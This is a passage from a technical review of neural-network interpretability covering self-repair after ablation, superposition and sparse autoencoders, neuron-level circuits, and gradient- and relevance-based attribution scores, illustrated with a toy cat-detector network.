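For 10.3% of the held-out prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% if one group must pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% if it must pass in twelve. Explaining a prompt here means accounting for what those layers contribute to the prediction, with the rest of the model still running. Some of the coverage is due to chance or to neurons that are useful in almost any group. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled the groups' members in a smaller run, the shuffled groups still covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups.

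The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on wider collections of neurons, or on small groups that the method missed. For example, the method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it cannot find neurons that act at earlier tokens. The groups it finds tend to handle simple tasks. Of the groups that a language model classified, 42% involve common phrases such as "each other", while less than 4% involve retrieval or computation, including arithmetic.

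### Later layers that compensate

Wang and colleagues found the clearest early case of compensation when they studied the name task from the previous section in the small version of GPT-2. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with John handing a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the margin between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to break down. The drop was small because eight other heads, the backup name movers, had begun to supply the name.

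Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times the total damage from removing each head separately.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers of a DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters can compensate for the loss of an earlier layer. They compared two measures on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player plays. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the top word. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers recalculate their outputs. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers that use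 the missing output, which would tend to make the total effect larger.

Two changes partly compensated for the ablation. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

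The second reason is that a later component may have been cancelling part of the removed component's effect, so no other component has to take over its job. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a simple example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If one component adds x to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. They found individual neurons that respond this way, but which neurons did so varied from prompt to prompt.

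Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. The rest of the model often compensated, an effect called self-repair, but the amount varied widely. Self-repair could offset nearly all of a head's effect on one word and hardly any of its effect on the next, and sometimes removing the head improved the prediction. Part of the compensation occurs because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before scoring the possible next words. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. By a rough estimate, this restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

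Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the two answers. Instead of simply removing the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength λ from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway between true and false) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement). They then measured what later components contributed at each strength. If a backup switches on only when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If a component always pushes against the core, its contribution E should follow a straight line,

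E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core and γ is negative. In the example from Rushing and Nanda, own is 0 and γ is −0.7x.

The results fit the straight line better. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. But Ahmad and colleagues had picked components that raise or lower words for truth and falsehood, and most of their evidence comes from this one task. On Wang and colleagues' task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Some components may still be genuine backups.

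Opposition of this kind is also common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer just added. So later components that respond to an ablation may already have been active before it.

### Why training might produce redundancy

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes redundancy. Dropout is a training method that silences randomly chosen units at each step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. A network can withstand this by storing the same information in several units, but Morcos and colleagues point out that it needs only enough copies to survive the fraction that dropout silences. They trained networks to recognize digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost little accuracy until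 the fraction of units removed exceeded the dropout rate. Beyond that point, those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly.

Zhou and colleagues also found that dropout spreads information out. When they trained AlexNet with half the units in its last convolutional layer silenced at each step, removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most. Some of the dependence moved to the previous layer, where units became more important for particular classes.

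This is good evidence that dropout can make single units less important in image networks, but it is much less certain that dropout causes self-repair in language models. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it, although it may have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2. The pattern that Patrawala and colleagues describe is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, even though their designs include dropout. In the open model OLMo 7B, the pattern was missing early in training and had begun to appear by about a fifth of the way through.

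McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself might occasionally break parts of a network, and so reward robustness even without dropout, but they call this conjecture. A backup may also simply be a component with a different main job. Rushing and Nanda saw GPT-2's backup heads copying names in ordinary text, so these heads may look like spares only because Wang and colleagues' sentences rarely require them. Rushing and Nanda also propose that the network's current state acts as a guess, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an early head fails to supply a name, the error persists and a later head can correct it. They acknowledge evidence against this as a general account, since failures in some basic kinds of head do not seem to be corrected this way.

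Redundancy can occur even if none of these explanations holds, because splitting a neuron into two copies doesn't change the loss and training may leave both copies in place.

### What a null result supports

If ablating a neuron changes nothing, the decision did not need that neuron on those inputs, with that replacement value and everything else intact. The neuron may still have contributed. In the cat network, for example, ablating neuron a changes nothing, even though a is sufficient by itself for the decision.

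Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup neuron can have the same activation, gradient and (zero) ablation effect as an irrelevant one. No score based only on those measurements can tell them apart, so one has to remove something else from the network first.

It is hard to know what to remove, because the small GPT-2 has about 680 million pairs of MLP neurons and redundancy can involve larger groups. Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from components already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, both in the intact model and with the known components removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With Wang and colleagues' three name movers removed, this method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The success rate dropped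 to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the search works only if one starts from the right components.

A large effect is easier to interpret, though its size can be misleading. Rushing and Nanda note that compensation is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still stand out. A test is more likely to misclassify borderline components.

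Finding no change after ablating a whole group of neurons is stronger evidence that they don't matter than finding no change after ablating one, but only if removing more neurons can never undo the damage from removing fewer. That condition fails when neurons cancel each other out. If one neuron adds 1 to the cat score and another subtracts 1, removing either alone changes the score, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

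## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

In the cat network, neurons a and b are easy to interpret because they respond only to cats. Neurons in trained networks are often harder to interpret, and for several years many researchers thought they were the wrong unit to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
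2. They do so because a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French".
3. The network therefore represents each feature by a pattern of activations across many neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a direction, because the activations of n neurons are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space.

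If all this is right, a list of neurons is a poor description of a decision, because each neuron helps represent many features and each feature involves many neurons. In 2026, however, several groups re-examined neurons with better tools and found them much easier to interpret than this argument suggests.

### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. The most famous example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early attempts to describe neurons in language models had little success. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 in Anthropic's 2023 study, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

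But a network can have polysemantic neurons without being short of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons. At first each feature has its own neuron, so their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so we can recover each feature exactly.

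Observers may also read some apparent meanings into neurons. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the texts that most strongly activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. They conclude that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons and how much from other causes.

The rotation preserves the stored information, but it would change what a network computes next, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU, for example, would turn (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71). The architecture therefore gives us a reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons, and researchers call the neurons' activations a privileged basis. There is less reason to expect any single entry of an MLP block's output to be meaningful, because each entry is a sum over all the neurons'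 output vectors and no nonlinearity acts on the entries one by one.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. A network stored only the two most important features when the features were often present, but if they were rare enough, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

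Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case, with three features and two neurons. Suppose the features are whiskers, wheels and wings, and their directions are 120 degrees apart:

whiskers (1, 0), wheels (−0.5, 0.87), wings (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the network adds up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two activations by the entries of that feature's direction, adds the results, and applies a ReLU. The table shows what happens when every feature that is present has strength 1.

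| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Whiskers, wheels, wings before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whiskers | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| wings | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| whiskers and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 values in the first three rows are interference, which arises because the directions overlap. The ReLU removes it completely when only one feature is present. With two features, both come out at half strength, and a picture with all three gives the same output as a picture with none.

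Some interference is unavoidable. If d directions of length 1 share m neurons, and d is greater than m, the squared overlaps between them, counting each pair in both orders, must total at least

d(d − m)/m

The minimum here is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The six ordered pairs each contribute 0.25, so this arrangement reaches the minimum.

The arrangement is still worthwhile if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of the three features contain more than one, so the readings are nearly always exact. A network that gave each neuron its own feature could not represent the third feature at all.

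Ablation gives odd results in such a network. Silencing neuron 2 has no effect on a picture with whiskers. On a picture with wheels, it leaves activations of −0.5 and 0, and the readings for wheels and wings are both 0.25, so the network can no longer tell them apart. Silencing neuron 1 removes all trace of whiskers, but only reduces the reading for wheels from 1 to 0.75. These results correctly describe what each neuron does, but it would be wrong to call neuron 1 "the whiskers neuron", since it also responds to wheels and wings.

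### Rewriting activations as features

If features are directions, the obvious remedy is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to do so. Given a list of activations x, it computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of which should be zero, and uses them to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here W, b and c are learned weights and biases, and each dᵢ is a learned direction. In its simplest form, training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), which discourages the SAE from using unnecessary features. A perfect SAE for the example above would rewrite the activations −0.5 and 0.87 as "wheels, 1". A related tool, the transcoder, takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output from a few active features, so it can replace the block's computation.

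An SAE only approximates the activations. Even if it has found exactly the right direction, the penalty makes it understate the feature's strength. For a single feature of strength 1, (1 − f)² + λf is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE outputs 0.9.

The total error can be far larger. Shi and colleagues collected published figures, including SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to a third unexplained. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted the unexplained share to the number of features n in the SAE:

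0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. If it holds beyond the tested sizes, no number of features would bring the figure below 18.6%. In another study, which used a 10-million-feature transcoder on an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence on the output passed through error terms, which represent what the features fail to reconstruct. These terms have no description, so part of the explanation is missing.

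The features can also be misleading. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which an SAE learns "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but no general feature for punctuation. Larger SAEs split features more. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some cases that a more specialised feature covers. For example, a feature for female names may respond to every female name except Lily, because "Lily" has a separate feature.

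The penalty explains why training can favour absorption. Suppose the network represents "female name" and "Lily" by two directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 when the text mentions Lily. An SAE that uses a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. An investigator who then checks whether the "female name" feature influenced an answer about Lily will find that it was inactive, even though the network did represent Lily as a female name.

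Splitting need not reflect anything in the network. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with two clusters of points, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features scored better on error and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two features.

Training the same tool twice can also give different features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had about a million features, but only 22,000 of them closely matched a feature in the other. Two investigators could therefore explain the same decision with largely different lists of features.

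### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues suspected that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the entries of the MLP block's output to represent neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, which are a privileged basis, and needed circuits about 100 times smaller.

They judged a circuit by two numbers. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the margin between two answers. Write m(C) for its value when the circuit C runs normally and all other components under test are ablated, m(rest) for its value when only the circuit is ablated, m(all) for the intact network and m(none) for the network with everything under test ablated. Then

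faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Faithfulness measures how sufficient a circuit is, and completeness measures how necessary it is. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain when the circuit is removed.

The cat network shows why both measures are needed. With zero ablation and the cat score as m, m(all) is 3 and m(none) is 0. A circuit containing only neuron a has a faithfulness of 2/3, since a alone scores 2. Its completeness is 1, the worst possible value, because b and c still produce the full score of 3 without neuron a. Adding b to the circuit leaves faithfulness at 2/3 but improves completeness to 1/3, so faithfulness alone would not reveal that the smaller circuit had left out a backup.

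Arora and colleagues tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model must, for example, continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They ranked neurons with relevance patching, a fast gradient-based attribution method, and set the neurons outside the circuit to their average activations. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token. About 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the behaviour, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two. SAE features did not give sparser circuits.

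Choosing between a singular and a plural verb is a narrow task, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps, using the chat version of the model. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. From the 257 neurons their method selected for this question, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then changed the strength of each group in turn. For five of the six, this changed the model's top answer, mostly in sensible ways. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

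By changing the strength of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, Arora and colleagues could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. This is good evidence that the model uses a readable intermediate step. But the groups contain less than a tenth of the selected neurons, and they chose those neurons partly because they were easy to describe. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

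### Do most neurons have one job?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. A neuron's positive and negative activations add opposite vectors to the residual stream, so Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

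Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too literally, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor could call that one job or several.

The proposed explanation for most of the mixing is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing gradually comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that it grouped unrelated texts arbitrarily. If recursive generalization produced the grouping, an investigator can hope to find the reason for it. Under superposition, unrelated features can share a neuron simply because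 they rarely occur together, so an investigator can learn almost nothing from the grouping.

Cammarata also disputes an early example of superposition in a real image network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata helped find that circuit but now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Results from retrained image networks also support this view. Still, Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and showing that one famous example was a mistake is much easier than showing that superposition is rare.

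The companion study by Tigges and colleagues, published in November 2026, gives more systematic evidence. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, or "experts". When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

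Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Activations simulated from a neuron's written description could undo 73% of the restorable damage caused by ablating that neuron. This is a harder test than predicting when the neuron fires, because the simulated activations have to reproduce its effect on the model. The researchers still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

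Work on transcoders, which are intended to replace neurons, partly supports this view. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, with weights that point in almost the same directions. Across 13 transcoders, these copies made up close to half of the active features in late layers but were much less common in early layers. In most of their training runs, copies also made up more than half of the features that recurred with different random starting weights.

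In the same study, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less so when the test included weaker activations. Neurons were also poor at representing specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase was most active on a text that contained it, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no dedicated "red" neuron. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did isolate the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents all the additional concepts that transcoders find.

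Shone and Dunlap studied the question by looking at neurons' outputs. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still contribute the same thing to each answer, like the neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

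These readings depend on the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal state into concepts by averaging how small changes at an intermediate layer affect later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions in the average contribute very noisy gradients, and they have developed an improved version of the lens. The 1% figure therefore depends on the quality of the lens as well as the neurons.

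Neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered a model's behaviour about as well with neurons' output vectors as with trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

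A model may need only a small share of its neurons and still need many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from the study by Tigges and colleagues. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons needed per token fell as the models grew, but the number rose.

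| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect description, nobody could read all the descriptions to understand why the model chose a single word.

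The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router selects. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% rather than 7.8% of its active neurons under the original rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit.

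The figure of 286,000 neurons is hard to compare with the 200 of Arora and colleagues because the two were measured differently. The 200 neurons preserve the margin between two forms of a verb, with all other neurons held at their averages. The larger figure is the number kept to preserve the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary on ordinary text, with all other neurons set to zero, which can do more damage than holding them at their averages. It is also an upper limit, because inneratom-ai kept the neurons with the strongest activations, and a better choice might preserve the predictions with fewer. The smaller figure is more relevant for explaining why a model chose "have" over "has", but it is of little use for estimating how many neurons the model needs to write a paragraph.

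The choice of text may also matter. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that conclusions about neurons depend on the texts researchers sample, and that interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron might play a different role on these inputs than on ordinary web pages.

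### Readable neurons and responsible neurons

The 2026 results are good evidence that the case against neurons was overstated, especially for strong activations in the later layers of modern language models. They don't show that every feature has its own neuron, as the "red" example makes clear. For many questions, though, an investigator can now start with neurons and turn to SAEs or transcoders where neurons are too coarse.

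Even so, being able to interpret a neuron doesn't show that the network's decision depends on it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. An investigator could describe each of them correctly and still not know which ones the answer depended on. A better unit would not solve this problem, because features can be redundant too. If a and b in the cat network were SAE features instead of neurons, ablating them would give the same results.

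## Attribution scores from gradients and relevance

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons at every token, far too many to ablate one by one for each prediction. Arora and colleagues instead chose the neurons for their circuits with an attribution score, which estimates every neuron's contribution at once. Depending on the score, this takes from one to a few hundred backward passes. The scores in common use give different results even for the three neurons of the cat network.

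### Activation times gradient

The simplest score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the class score. With hᵢ for the activation of neuron i and s for the class score, it is

hᵢ · ∂s/∂hᵢ

The product estimates how much s would fall under zero ablation, and the estimate is exact if the gradient stays constant while the activation goes from hᵢ to zero. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its activation on another input by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations.

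On a picture of a cat, a + b is 2, so min(a + b, 1) has reached its limit and a slight change in a or b does not affect s. The gradients for a, b and c are therefore 0, 0 and 1. Every activation is 1, so the scores are also 0, 0 and 1. These scores match the drops in s from ablating one neuron at a time, but they add up to only 1, while s is 3.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses almost the same example and calls the problem saturation. It also shows that the gradient can make a contribution look too large. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −10 and an input of 10.1 outputs 0.1, but the input times the gradient is 10.1.

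DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input and replaces each gradient with a ratio, the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input. For this example, the cat network needs an extra neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a − b). As a and b go from 0 on the reference to 1 on the cat picture, the neuron's input (1 − a − b) falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore 0.5, whereas the gradient on the cat picture is 0. DeepLIFT gives a and b a score of 1 each.

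### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline, which stands for the absence of any evidence, and ends at the actual input. They designed the method for pixels, but it works equally well for the activations of a hidden layer. With h′ for the baseline activations, the integrated gradient of neuron i is

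(hᵢ − h′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂hᵢ dα

where the gradient is taken at the point h′ + α(h − h′). The integral is simply the average gradient as α goes from 0 to 1 and the activations move in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough.

Suppose the baseline for the cat network is zero for all three neurons. At each point on the line, a, b and c all equal α. While α is below 0.5, a + b is less than 1 and the gradient for a is 2. Beyond that point the gradient is 0, so the average is 1 and a scores 1. Neuron b scores 1 for the same reason. Neuron c has a gradient of 1 throughout, so it also scores 1. The three scores add up to 3, which is the cat score minus the score at the baseline.

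This property is called completeness. It holds because each small step along the path changes s by the sum, over all neurons, of the neuron's gradient times the small change in its activation. Adding up the steps gives the total change in s, already divided among the neurons. Completeness holds for any path between the two points, so it does not determine which path to use. The table shows what happens when the activations of the cat network rise from zero in different ways.

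| How the activations rise | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| a first, then b, then c | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| b first, then a, then c | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| each separately, with the other two left on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores in the last row come from three separate paths, each with its own starting point, so they don't have to add up to 3. They match the result of activation times gradient.

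Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it preserves symmetry. Neurons a and b are interchangeable in the cat network and have the same activation, so they should get the same score. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every network, but averaging over several paths can too. Shapley values do this by averaging over every order in which the neurons could switch on.

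The two symmetric methods can give very different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of an output min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the straight line from zero, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets the whole score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Averaging over the two orders of switching the inputs on gives each 1/2. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. If x₁ and x₂ are neurons, the straight-line method gives x₂ a score of zero even though ablating it reduces the output from 1 to 0.

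The choice of path is therefore a substantive assumption about which partly active states of the network should count. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for all path methods, noting that the two endpoints alone determine the total, but the individual scores also depend on the route between them.

The baseline is also an assumption. If it consists of the activations on a picture of a lorry, c starts at 1 and stays there. The scores become 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2, the difference between the cat scores for a picture of a cat and a picture of a lorry. Zero ablation and mean ablation also gave different results for c because they compare it with different baselines.

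### Conductance

Moving the activations in a straight line can take a hidden layer through states that no picture would produce. Conductance, the score Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in the study described in the first section, avoids this by changing the picture. It starts from a black image, brightens it step by step into the real one, and lets the network compute the activations at each step. With xᵢ for the pixels of the picture and x′ᵢ for those of the black image, the conductance of a neuron y is

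Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

The formula looks expensive because it needs the effect of every pixel on every neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it doesn't. The pixels' effects on y, added together, are just the rate at which y changes as the picture brightens, so the formula reduces to

∫₀¹ ∂s/∂y · dy/dα dα

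To compute conductance, one runs the network on a series of gradually brighter pictures, multiplies the gradient of s with respect to y at each step by the change in y since the previous picture, and adds up the products. Conductance is thus another path method and also satisfies completeness, but the network's earlier layers determine its path.

In the cat network, c outputs 1 even for a black image, so its conductance is 0. If a and b grow at the same rate as the picture brightens, each scores 1. But if a reaches 1 before b begins to respond, a scores 2 and b scores 0. Both neurons respond identically to the full picture, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from their responses to dimmer versions of it.

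Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the effects of ablating single filters, using 100 pictures. Activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92 with the ablation effects, conductance 0.79, and the activation alone 0.07. They point out that this test favours activation times gradient, because ablating one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient.

Their other test measured how well each score finds filters that are useful for recognising a class. They used each score to select a few filters, then trained a small classifier to distinguish five classes using only those filters. With five filters, the classifiers based on conductance were right 69% of the time, compared with 57% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the gap shrank to 88% against 84%. So conductance was better than activation times gradient at finding informative filters, but worse at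 predicting the effects of single ablations.

Completeness applies to a whole layer, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate for a subset of its neurons. For example, the integrated gradients of a and b correctly predict that ablating both lowers the output by 2, but the score of a wrongly predicts that ablating a alone lowers it by 1. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested subsets in a network for handwritten digits. They ablated the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their activations on a black image, and compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation, so integrating along the path brought no benefit. DeepLIFT's error was much lower, at 145.7. They warn that conductance and the simpler score may not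 perform equally in other networks, but their result shows that a score can satisfy completeness without predicting group ablations better than a simpler score.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it up at each layer. The share that a neuron holds is its relevance, R. Under the basic rule, neuron j divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum:

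Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( hᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ hₖwₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j. The shares add up to the whole, so the total relevance in each layer equals the class score. Sarpong and Commey describe two common variants. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the fraction stable when the denominator is close to zero, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.

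To apply LRP to the cat network, we have to say how the network computes min(a + b, 1). With one extra neuron r = ReLU(1 − a − b), the cat score is

s = 2 − 2r + c

On a cat, r is 0 and contributes nothing to s. The constant 2 is a bias, not a neuron, so c is the only neuron that contributes. It receives the entire relevance of 3, and neurons a and b receive none.

Another network could compute exactly the same score with two extra neurons, p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 1):

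s = 2p − 2q + c

When the input is a cat, p is 2 and q is 1, so p, q and c contribute 4, −2 and 1. Neuron p passes 2 to each of a and b, and q passes −1 to each, so a, b and c all have a final score of 1.

Both sets of scores add up to 3, and a, b and c are the same in both networks. Yet in the first network, LRP assigns the whole cat score to the one neuron that cannot distinguish a cat from a lorry. If LRP instead leaves the biases their share of the relevance, both networks give 0, 0 and 1, with the remaining 2 assigned to constants. This is activation times gradient again. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje report more generally that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original LRP rules were equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to multiplying each input by its gradient.

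Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a flaw that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores for networks that always produce the same output. Any neuron's score must depend partly on how the network is built. But the two networks here have the same neurons being scored and differ only in how later neurons combine them, so it is hard to see why c should be three times as important in one as in the other.

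### Relevance patching

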